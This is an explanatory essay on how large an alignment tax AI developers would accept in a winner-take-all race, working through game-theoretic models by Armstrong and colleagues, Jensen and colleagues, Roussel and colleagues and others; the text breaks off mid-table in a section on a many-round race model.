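# How large an alignment tax can survive a winner-take-all AI race

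## What an alignment tax is, and the claim that a race drives it to zero

An alignment tax is the extra money, time or performance a developer gives up to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe, compared with building an equally useful system without the safety work. The tax matters most when several developers are competing to build the same powerful technology. Some argue that if the first developer to finish takes everything, any safety measure that carries a tax raises the odds of losing everything, so every developer will drop it.

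*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this worry an early mathematical form. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each has a reason to finish first "by skimping on safety precautions if need be". If a race does drive the alignment tax to zero, then the only useful safety research is research that leads to a method with no tax or a rule that binds every competitor at once. Otherwise, there is some largest tax that a developer would still accept, here called the tolerable tax, and the question is how large it is.

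### Where the idea comes from

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky 2017) describes the core of the idea in terms of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than one-in-four chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued by analogy with space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment, which supports expecting a tax above zero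 more than it supports a particular size.

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with popularizing the term "alignment tax". In a 2019 talk called "Current work in AI alignment", he divided the possible responses into paying the tax and reducing it. In the Alignment Forum's summary of his view, paying the tax means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Reducing it means either advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or making existing algorithms more alignable, until developers will bear the remaining cost.

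According to the same summary, with no tax an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. Most researchers expect the tax to fall somewhere in between, where the two responses depend on each other. Christiano made this point in reply to Rose (2019), who had asked in the online post *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk* what good it does to design a very safe car if nobody buys it. Christiano answered that success combines making safety easy with getting people to care or to regulate, and that if safety is easy, only mild coordination is needed. Rose took this to mean that an efficiency gap below about 10% would make social solutions much more tractable.

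### Weaker, later or more expensive

Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, defined three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the time of ChatGPT's release. A performance tax is the loss of ability relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power, and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw trained model into one aligned well enough to release.

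Leike also proposed a way to put a price on lost performance, which is to ask how much more computing power the aligned model needs to catch up with the unaligned one. Suppose the aligned model matches its rival only if it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer. It then uses 100% more computing power, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten and a single attempt otherwise, the extra is three attempts on a tenth of the tasks, or 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which counts the original attempt as part of the tax.)

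Delay is harder to make up with money because much alignment training has to happen in sequence. Developers collect demonstrations, train on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to score answers, and only then train the main model against those scores. Spending more does not let a company change that order. Computing power and researchers used for safety are also unavailable for the company's next model, so in a race even a monetary tax tends to cause delay.

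How much an alignment tax matters depends on what the system is for. In a competitive market, Leike thought, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both were more widely adopted, although Leike cautioned that the products differed in other ways too. A company that uses AI internally for alignment research may be able to accept a much larger tax. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model before any tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%. Rose became hopeful at the same 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive, but their views are compatible. Leike had in mind a company acting alone in a market, while Rose had in mind a group of developers whom regulators or moral pressure might persuade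 to accept the tax.

This kind of market pressure exists even without a winner-take-all race. Leike pointed out that a company with no competitors still loses something when its model is less useful or arrives late. The tax is sometimes negative, as when customers prefer the aligned model to the raw one. The race claim is about a harsher contest, in which a developer can lose the whole prize by being slightly slower.

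How long an alignment tax lasts matters as well as its size. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compared problems that engineers solve once with problems that keep coming back. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals and add little overhead. Computer security needs continuing work because each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it. He described the general case as a curve showing the safety investment a technology needs at each level of capability, as a fraction of the investment in capability. He suggested that coordination gets harder when the curve's peak is higher, arrives more suddenly or lasts longer. The level at which the curve settles also matters, since competition has more time to wear down a permanent tax. For AI, he expected the peak to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

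Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, meaning a follower would need six months to reach its present capability. A single safety project that delays the leader by two months leaves a lead of four. Suppose instead that the leader diverts a steady 10% of its resources to safety, that its progress slows in proportion, and that its rival diverts nothing. The leader then loses a tenth of a month every month, and the lead is gone after five years. At 20%, it is gone after two and a half years. If the race is long enough, a modest ongoing slowdown can therefore use up a lead that would easily cover a larger one-off delay.

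### What the winner is supposed to take

In a winner-take-all race, nearly all the value goes to whoever finishes first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the phrase to AI development. It describes companies that match one another's cuts in safety testing until all of them invest less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions hardly change.

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom discussed the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold depends on the holder's situation, so a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might fall well short today.

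Researchers disagree about whether AI could give any developer such an advantage. Suppose, for the sake of the argument, that it could.

### A race between two developers

Two ideas from economics make the race claim precise. A developer's expected utility is the average of the values it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each competitor, such that no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

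Suppose two equally capable developers each choose whether to accept the alignment tax or skip it. Each values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Since the winner takes everything, each also values losing at 0. A developer that accepts the tax never causes a catastrophe, while one that skips it and wins causes one 30% of the time. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accepts the tax, the other wins 90% of the time. The table gives a developer's expected utility.

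| | Rival pays | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay the tax** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Skip the tax** | 0.63 | 0.35 |

If the rival pays the tax, skipping it gives a 90% chance of winning and a 70% chance that the victory is safe. That makes a 0.63 chance of a safe win, versus 0.50 from paying. If the rival skips, a developer who pays has little chance of winning, so skipping is again better. Both developers therefore skip, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Each then has a 0.35 chance of a safe win, compared with 0.50 if both had paid, and the world faces a 30% chance of catastrophe instead of none. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or misinformed. In practice the decline in safety may be gradual. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might repeatedly cut its safety a little in response to cuts by the others.

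This is the most convincing case for the race claim, but it depends on the numbers. If the chance of catastrophe rises from 30% to 60%, skipping the tax against a rival that accepts it yields only 0.36, so when both developers accept the tax, neither has a reason to switch. When both skip it, neither has a reason to switch either, because skipping still yields 0.20 and accepting yields 0.10. The race now has two equilibria, one safe and one dangerous. Above 80%, accepting the tax is better whatever the rival does. These thresholds would be lower if a developer saw some value in a rival's safe victory.

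The size of the tax matters as much as the size of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is again 30%, but the tax is small enough that a developer that does the safety work wins 45% of the time against one that skips it, then doing the work is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore do it, even though the winner still takes everything and the tax is still above zero.

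More elaborate models show a similar pattern. Economists have studied races for a single prize since the patent-race models of the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats recent work on AI as part of that research. It reviews a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low, but a high risk rules this out.

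### What it means for the tax to survive

People debating whether safety can survive a race often mean different things by "survive". In the most demanding sense, a developer does the safety work regardless of what its rivals do. In the example, this happens when the risk of catastrophe is very high or the tax is very small. The developer then needs neither a treaty nor trust in its rivals, because skipping the work would leave it worse off even if they skipped it too.

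A weaker sense is that every developer bears the tax in equilibrium because the others do. A tax that falls on all competitors need not change their order in the race. In the two-player model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers that follow safety precautions move more slowly than those that ignore them, yet two safe developers finish at the same time and split the prize. This arrangement is weak because it depends on what each developer believes about the others. In the simplified race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more strongly towards the unsafe option. The game had no real catastrophe at the end, so the result is better evidence of how people respond to rivals than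 of what an AI company would do.

In the least demanding sense, an alignment tax survives if the winning developer happens to have paid it. Only the winner's safety counts in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, since the losers never finish their systems, so the outcome can be good even when some competitors skip safety work. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, full safety work takes four months, and skipping it brings a 30% chance of catastrophe. If A does the work and B skips it, A still finishes two months ahead. Suppose also that A has a 5% chance of a three-month setback, which would let B win only if A had done the work and B had skipped it. If winning safely is worth 1 and any other outcome 0, A's expected utility is 0.95 from doing the work and 0.70 from skipping it. B's is 0.035 from skipping the work and zero from doing it. Neither gains by switching, so this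 is a Nash equilibrium in which only A pays the tax. The winner has paid the full tax 95% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 1.5% (the 5% chance that B wins, times 30%).

Christiano had this possibility in mind when he wrote, in his exchange with Rose, of "surviving a degree of non-competitiveness in line with the size of their lead", though he warned that the real situation is messier. A can absorb only as much delay as it has lead. If A were only two months ahead, full safety would put it two months behind B, and it would have to do only part of the safety work or give up the race.

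## The largest tax one developer would choose to pay

A developer's lead sets a firm limit on how long it can delay only if the first to arrive is sure to win. In most races, a developer that falls a month behind may still win, and one that skips its safety work may win and then lose control of its own system. The largest alignment tax a developer would accept depends on how the risk of losing the race compares with the risk of losing control. The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration, though most of its parts come from published models.

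### The break-even point

As before, a developer values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Let w, the value of losing, be what it expects to get if a rival wins. If the developer skips the safety work, it wins with probability p₀, and its victory is safe with probability s₀. If it pays the tax, its chance of winning falls to p₁, but its victory is safe with a higher probability, s₁. Its expected utility is then

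Skipping: p₀s₀ + (1 − p₀)w

Paying: p₁s₁ + (1 − p₁)w

Subtracting w from both lines leaves p₀(s₀ − w) for skipping and p₁(s₁ − w) for paying, which is the chance of winning times whatever winning adds over losing. Paying is worthwhile if p₁(s₁ − w) is at least as large as p₀(s₀ − w). So long as a safe victory is worth more than losing, that rearranges to

(p₀ − p₁)/p₀ ≤ (s₁ − s₀)/(s₁ − w)

The left side is the proportion by which the tax lowers the developer's chance of winning. The right side is the largest proportional reduction the developer would accept. It grows with the risk that the safety work removes and shrinks as losing gets worse.

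Suppose a victory is safe 80% of the time without the safety work and 95% of the time with it, and losing is worth nothing. A developer would then give up at most 0.15/0.95, or about 16%, of its chance of winning to do the work. It would accept a drop from 50% to 42%, or from 10% to 8.4%.

The same condition explains the choices in the earlier two-developer example, where skipping the work brought a 30% chance of catastrophe. There s₀ is 0.70 and s₁ is 1, so a developer accepts a relative fall of at most 30% in its chance of winning. If its rival does the work, doing it too cuts the developer's chance from 90% to 50%, a fall of 44%, so it skips the work. With the smaller tax, doing the work against a rival that skips it cuts the developer's chance only from 50% to 45%, a fall of 10%, so it does the work.

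### What losing is worth

If losing is worth 0, the developer considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe. Many developers would not go that far. If losing is worth 0.5, perhaps because the winner would share much of the benefit, the largest acceptable fall doubles to 33%, because the developer gains less by winning. If losing is worth −1, the developer considers a rival's victory worse than a catastrophe, and the acceptable fall drops to 8%, so it would still accept some tax. The acceptable fall shrinks to 1% only when losing is worth about −14.

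If s₀ is below w, the developer would rather lose than win with the safety work undone, so winning more often by skipping the work makes it worse off. Suppose losing is worth 0.85 because the likely winner is careful and friendly. The formula then gives 150%, which means that no loss of competitiveness is too large. If losing were worth more than 0.95, the developer would do best to leave the race.

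Published models value losing differently. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the loser 0 if there is no disaster and every player −d if there is one. If we rescale the payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, losing without a disaster is worth d/(1 + d). This equals 0.5 if a disaster is as bad as winning is good. The worse the disaster, the closer the value of losing gets to 1 and the larger the tax a developer would accept.

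*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the loser gets the winner's level of safety multiplied by one minus the enmity between them. Losing is therefore worth less when the rival's system is less safe. Suppose a developer values a rival's safe victory at 0.6. If the rival's system is 95% safe, losing is worth 0.57 and the developer accepts a fall of 39% in its chance of winning. If the rival skips its own safety work and its system is only 80% safe, losing is worth 0.48 and the acceptable fall shrinks to 32%, even before counting any speed the rival gains by skipping that work.

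The closest published result to the break-even condition is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) that models two rival states instead of two companies. Each state either races towards artificial superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. After rescaling, the condition for a state to pause when its rival pauses is exactly the break-even condition, with s₀ at 0.85, s₁ at 1 and the value of losing at 1 − W/(1 + C).

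That expression distinguishes getting none of the prize from suffering a catastrophe, which the phrase "winner-take-all" runs together. Even with W at 1, so that the loser gets none of the prize, losing is worth 0.5 if a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, because the losing developer is still alive. In all of these models, losing is worth at least as much as a catastrophe, so the value of −1 above represents a stronger fear of losing than any of them assumes.

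### From a chance of winning to months of delay

Applying the break-even condition to a real tax requires a rule that converts a delay into a lower chance of winning. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes its use for wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, sport and technology races. In each case, a contestant's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with everyone else's.

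In the logistic version, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the contestants. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed it as an alternative to the ratio rule that economists were then using, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies it to AI companies' finish dates. With two developers, a lead of L months gives the front-runner odds of e^(κL), where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If the front-runner accepts a delay of t months, its odds become e^(κ(L − t)).

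Contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much each month of lead raises a company's odds of winning. When κ is 0, the winner is random, regardless of finishing dates. When κ is 0.075, each month of lead multiplies the odds by 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time, up from a third if all three are level. When κ is 1, a single month multiplies the odds by 2.7.

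Write f for the largest acceptable fall in the chance of winning. Combining it with the logistic rule gives the longest delay a developer would accept:

t = (1/κ) × ln[(1 + f × e^(κL)) / (1 − f)]

The table works this out with the same 80% and 95% chances of a safe victory.

| Value of losing | Largest fall in the chance of winning | Level rivals, κ = 0.075 | Level rivals, κ = 1 | Six-month lead, κ = 0.075 | Six-month lead, κ = 1 |
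|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 9.2 months | 21 days | 11.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 0 | 16% | 4.2 months | 10 days | 5.2 months | 4.3 months |
| −1 | 8% | 2.1 months | 5 days | 2.6 months | 3.5 months |

If losing is worth nothing and timing only loosely determines the winner (κ = 0.075), a developer with no lead would accept a four-month delay. The delay lowers its chance of winning but doesn't settle the race. At κ = 1, with the same safety work and the same prize, the developer would accept a delay of ten days because timing has more effect on who wins.

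Neither value of κ was measured. The 0.075 comes from a scenario in which that value makes racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. Other versions of the scenario give values from 0.061 to 0.096, for which the tolerable delay between evenly matched rivals would be 5.2 and 3.3 months respectively. The value of 1 is an example of a much sharper race.

One way to choose κ is to treat it as a measure of uncertainty. Jia and colleagues show that the logistic rule follows if each contestant's performance is its effort plus random noise with a particular distribution. If the noise is in finishing dates, κ = 0.075 implies that the gap between two developers' dates has a standard deviation of about two years, and κ = 1 implies a standard deviation of under two months. Someone who thinks forecasts of AI progress are off by years rather than weeks should therefore use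 a low κ.

The scenario behind the 0.075 is also loose because its prize is commercial leadership, which a company that arrives late can still win, for example because customers switch to a newer model. If the prize were a decisive strategic advantage that the first developer used immediately, latecomers could not win. The appropriate κ would then depend mostly on how uncertain the finishing dates were, and could be much higher.

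As the contest gets sharper, the delay the front-runner can tolerate first falls and then rises. With a six-month lead and losing worth nothing, it falls from 5.2 months at κ = 0.075 to 2.8 months at κ = 0.3, then rises to 4.3 months at κ = 1. In a loose contest, delay does little to reduce the front-runner's chance of winning. In a very sharp one, the front-runner is almost certain to win until its lead is nearly gone. The front-runner tolerates less delay in between, where its lead improves its chances a good deal and each month of delay noticeably reduces that advantage.

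Extra competitors reduce the tolerable delay, with a third rival, also level, bringing it down from 4.2 months to 3.3 at κ = 0.075. It stays above 2.3 months however many level rivals there are, because a developer with a small chance of winning has less to lose from delay.

### When the tolerable tax is zero

If the developer believes the safety work removes no risk (s₁ = s₀), the tolerable tax is zero. It will refuse even a day's delay, however long its lead and however loose the contest, unless the delay does it no harm. A developer may believe this because it is sure its system is already safe, or because it thinks the particular safety measure is useless. In both cases the race is a secondary cause of the refusal, and evidence about the risk is what would change the developer's mind.

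The tolerable tax for level rivals also goes to zero as κ grows without limit and the smallest delay comes to decide who wins. At κ = 10, two level developers would each accept a tax of about one day. Jia and colleagues compare the limiting case to an auction in which everyone pays and only the highest bidder gets the prize.

The same limit has the opposite effect for a front-runner. At κ = 10, a developer with a six-month lead would accept a delay of 5.8 months, and in the limit it would accept a delay of almost the full six. The simple rule about delay and lead is therefore correct for a perfectly sharp contest. For a developer that is behind, the tolerable delay shrinks to zero, as it does for one that is level, but its chance of winning also shrinks to zero, so the choice soon hardly matters to it.

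A winner-take-all race drives the alignment tax to zero only if rivals are close, tiny differences in timing determine who gets the prize, and developers prefer an unsafe victory to losing. A developer who would rather lose than win unsafely would accept the tax even if the smallest lead decided the race.

### Differences or ratios

The logistic rule is a modelling choice. Jensen and colleagues instead assume that a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all systems in the race. If one system scores 60 and the other 40, the first developer has a 60% chance. They also assume that performance grows as a power of the compute used, because experiments on neural networks have found that pattern.

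Under this rule, the natural unit for the tax is lost performance instead of lost time. With the same chances of a safe victory, two evenly matched rivals would each accept a performance loss of up to 27% if losing is worth 0, 50% if it is worth 0.5, and 14% if it is worth −1. In the worked cases where performance rises with the square root of computing power, a 27% loss corresponds to diverting 47% of that power to safety. The tolerable tax stays above zero as long as the safety work removes some risk, because a tiny loss of performance can only slightly reduce the odds of winning.

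The acceptable loss is this large more because of a fixed setting than because of the ratio itself. Hirshleifer's ratio rule raises the ratio of efforts to a power, which he called the mass effect parameter, and Jensen and colleagues set that power to 1. If the power were 10, evenly matched rivals would accept a performance loss of only about 3%, and as the power grows without limit, the loss they would accept falls to zero.

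Jia and colleagues note that putting efforts on a logarithmic scale turns one of the two rules into the other. If performance grows exponentially over time, a fixed number of months corresponds to a fixed ratio of performance, and the ratio rule becomes the logistic rule with κ equal to the growth rate. Suppose computing power doubles every six months, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, and performance rises with the square root of computing power. Performance then doubles every year, which makes κ about 0.058 and the tolerable delay for level rivals about five and a half months. This is near the earlier figure of 4.2 months, but both figures rest on assumed inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

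Under this conversion, κ may also not stay constant. If AI systems speed up AI research, performance grows faster near the end of the race, and each month of delay means giving up a larger share of that performance. A developer could then reject a delay that it would have accepted a year earlier.

The rules differ most when a developer does very little. Hirshleifer objected that under the ratio rule, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits any amount. Both sides can therefore never stand down, because either could move from an even chance to certain victory by committing a trivial amount. Under the logistic rule, that first step brings only a small gain, so mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if κ is low enough. Hirshleifer thought the ratio rule suited battles with full information on open ground, while the logistic rule suited conflicts with refuges,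 poor information and tired victors. AI development seems closer to the logistic case, since its projects are secret and its methods uncertain.

### What the formula leaves out

The break-even formula assumes that a developer does either all of the safety work or none, but a developer can also do part of it. An extra month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that a victory is safe by more than κ(1 − p)(s − w), where p is the current chance of winning and s is the current chance that a victory is safe. For level rivals who have done no safety work, with losing worth nothing, this threshold is 3 percentage points a month at κ = 0.075 and 40 points a month at κ = 1. If the first weeks of safety work remove the most risk, a developer may do only those weeks of work and stop well before the break-even delay.

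The table assumes that the rival accepts no delay, but a rival may do the same safety work, in which case the developer loses less ground. For two level developers, if losing is worth nothing, a shared delay is stable up to 5.1 months at κ = 0.075, compared with 4.2 months for a developer that delays alone. At κ = 1, the limit is 12 days for a shared delay and 10 days for a developer that delays alone.

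The rival's choice matters more in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because a rival that races adds its own risk of catastrophe as well as its speed. For two equally capable states in a sharp, winner-take-all contest, their thresholds imply that each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, the threshold rises to 8.9. Between those values, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race. Which of these happens depends on what each state expects of the other, so a calculation for one developer cannot predict it. Both thresholds also depend on the paper's assumption that removing a 15% risk means giving up an equal 0.15 units of capability, and they would be lower if safety required a smaller sacrifice.

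Roussel and colleagues list the single, simultaneous choice as a limitation of their model. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, the firms race when risk is low and do not race when it is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing (slowing down so that safety research can keep up) can be an equilibrium. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing. Each firm can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, so the prospect of a future race can hold both back today. A model with a single choice cannot capture this effect.

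Repeated rounds can also make developers less safe. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants were more likely to keep choosing the unsafe option after a round in which both players had chosen it. If companies behave similarly, mutual cuts to safety in one round could lower the tax they will accept in the next, even if their estimates of the risk stay the same.

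Finally, nobody knows s₀ or s₁. A developer that makes one choice and cares only about its average result can put its best estimates into the formula, but the answer is very sensitive to them. Suppose the rivals are evenly matched, κ = 0.075, losing is worth nothing, and safety work makes a victory 95% safe. A developer that estimates s₀ at 0.93 would then accept about 17 days of delay, while one that estimates it at 0.50 would accept nearly 14 months.

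Jensen and colleagues model this kind of disagreement by letting developers hold different beliefs about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides. This makes a race more dangerous than one would expect from the developers' average belief. Among otherwise equal developers, the one most confident that its system is safe without further work accepts the least delay, so it is the most likely to finish first.

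## Two models in which the first to finish takes the whole prize

The break-even formula takes the rival's choice as given. Two models instead give the equilibrium of all the developers' choices when the first to finish takes the whole prize and luck doesn't affect who finishes first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues (2013; journal version 2016), each team decides once how careful to be. *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), models a race of many rounds. Both models leave room for some safety work, but each has cases in which the tolerable tax is exactly zero.

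### Trading speed for safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, its potential speed without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

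A weaker team can therefore win by being careless. If one team has capability 1.5 and chooses safety 0.8, its score is 0.7. A rival with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4 scores 0.8 and wins, and the chance of disaster is then 60%.

The model subtracts a team's safety level directly from its score, so total safety always takes away one unit of capability. This full alignment tax is the unit for everything else in the model. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is 2, the strongest possible team leads the weakest possible team by twice the full tax. If μ is 0.5, no team can have a lead as large as the full tax. Because μ is measured in units of the tax, halving the tax doubles μ.

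The teams can also care who wins. A team's own success is again worth 1 and a disaster 0, but a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When two teams have the same safety level s, each gains s × e by winning instead of losing.

### What the teams know about one another

The equilibrium depends on how much the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

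All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, so the cut gains the team ε × se/μ. The cut also makes the team's existing wins riskier, which costs it ε/n. Safety settles where the gain equals the loss:

s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2. Ignorance has the same effect here as a low contest sensitivity, because a team that cuts corners can't be sure the cut will change the result. For two teams, a small cut raises the chance of winning as much as in a logistic contest with κ = 4/μ, with κ now measured per unit of capability instead of per month.

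Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not the others'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster than from a slower pace. A weak team wins so rarely that a gamble costs it little. In equilibrium, safety rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 1:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A team that cuts safety by ε loses ε times that probability in expected payoff. Its gain depends on how many rivals the cut lets it pass. If each extra unit of capability goes with k extra units of safety, scores rise by only 1 − k per unit of capability, so a cut of ε takes a team past rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, and solving for k gives the formula. With two teams at e = 1, each chooses a safety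 level equal to half its capability.

The third possibility is that every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the front-runner's lead over the second team. To overtake a front-runner that has chosen safety s, the follower must cut its own safety below s − Δ. Its win would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, so that is all the win is worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower undercuts only if

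s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The front-runner can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

At e = 1 the front-runner can give up its whole lead for safety, and at e = 0.5 it can give up twice its lead. Tied teams take no precautions, since either could win by being slightly less safe than the other. If a gap in capability translates directly into time, a six-month lead covers a six-month tax at e = 1 and a twelve-month tax at e = 0.5. If the tax is larger, the front-runner still takes precautions up to Δ/e.

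The front-runner can choose a safety level above its lead only if the follower does some safety work too. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e = 0.5. The front-runner chooses 0.4, and for this to hold the follower must choose at least 0.2, since anything lower would put it ahead. The follower gains nothing by going lower, because a rival's win at safety 0.4 is worth 0.2 to it, as much as its own win at 0.2. But a follower that expects to lose has no particular reason to choose one safety level over another. If it chose 0, the front-runner could choose at most 0.2 without falling behind, and that is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore range from Δ to Δ/e. The bottom of the range is more secure, because a front-runner whose safety level is no higher than its lead can't be overtaken, even by a follower that takes no precautions.

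### How dangerous the race is

The overall chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. When no team knows any capability, even its own, the chance is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When each team knows only its own, it is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is at most en − e + 1. When every team knows all the capabilities, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is at most e, and a longer formula covers higher values. The table gives the results for two teams.

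| | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from the top row to the middle row is equivalent to halving the alignment tax, and going from the top row to the bottom row halves the enmity. Both changes have the same effect when the teams know no one's capability or everyone's, because then only the ratio of μ to e matters. A team that knows only its own capability responds more to halving the tax, which doubles its capability relative to the tax, while halving the enmity lowers the divisor en − e + 1 only from 2 to 1.5.

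The 42% risk in the middle row is an average over very different races. In a quarter of them, the front-runner's lead is at least as large as the tax, so the front-runner covers all of the tax and the risk is zero. In the rest, the lead covers only part of the tax, and the risk approaches 100% as the lead approaches zero.

Armstrong and colleagues say their most surprising result is that the danger increases as teams know more about capabilities. Their formulas support only the narrower claim that a race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing than when they know something. In the bottom row of the table, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, which they acknowledge in their discussion for races with low μ and low enmity.

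At high μ, disaster is less likely when teams know only their own capability. Only a weak team then takes risks, and it wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams can be nearly level, and the winner then takes large risks. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster for two teams is 3% if they know only their own capabilities and about 10% if they know both. In the abstract of the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues make the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting in "more realistic models and analysis". But in at least one later model, Fudenberg and Koh's race, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

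Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams at μ = 2 and e = 1, the three risks in the middle row become 60%, 67% and 67%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a similar result from a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The exception is a race with high μ in which teams know only their own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

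As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. This is the race claim in its pure form, and it holds only if full safety would set a team back by far more than any difference in ability between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done about μ directly, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They suggested more ways to reduce enmity, including sharing discoveries, merging projects and adopting common aims.

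### A race of many rounds

Han and colleagues model a race to complete W rounds of work. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost c, or unsafely, at no extra cost and v times the speed. The developers also share an income b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete all the work wins a large prize, B, and developers that finish together split it.

A developer that works unsafely in every round has a probability r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it works unsafely half the time, the probability is r/2. In each round, others may also discover the unsafe work, and the developer then earns no income that round.

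This model has a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try something else, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Biologists developed this approach, evolutionary game theory, to study which behaviours spread in a population. Han and colleagues allow three behaviours: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying what the rival did in the previous round.

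In their example of a short race, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 a round. The income of 4 a round and the cost of safe work, 1 a round, hardly matter by comparison. If we count the prize per round as 1, a developer's average earnings per round are roughly as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
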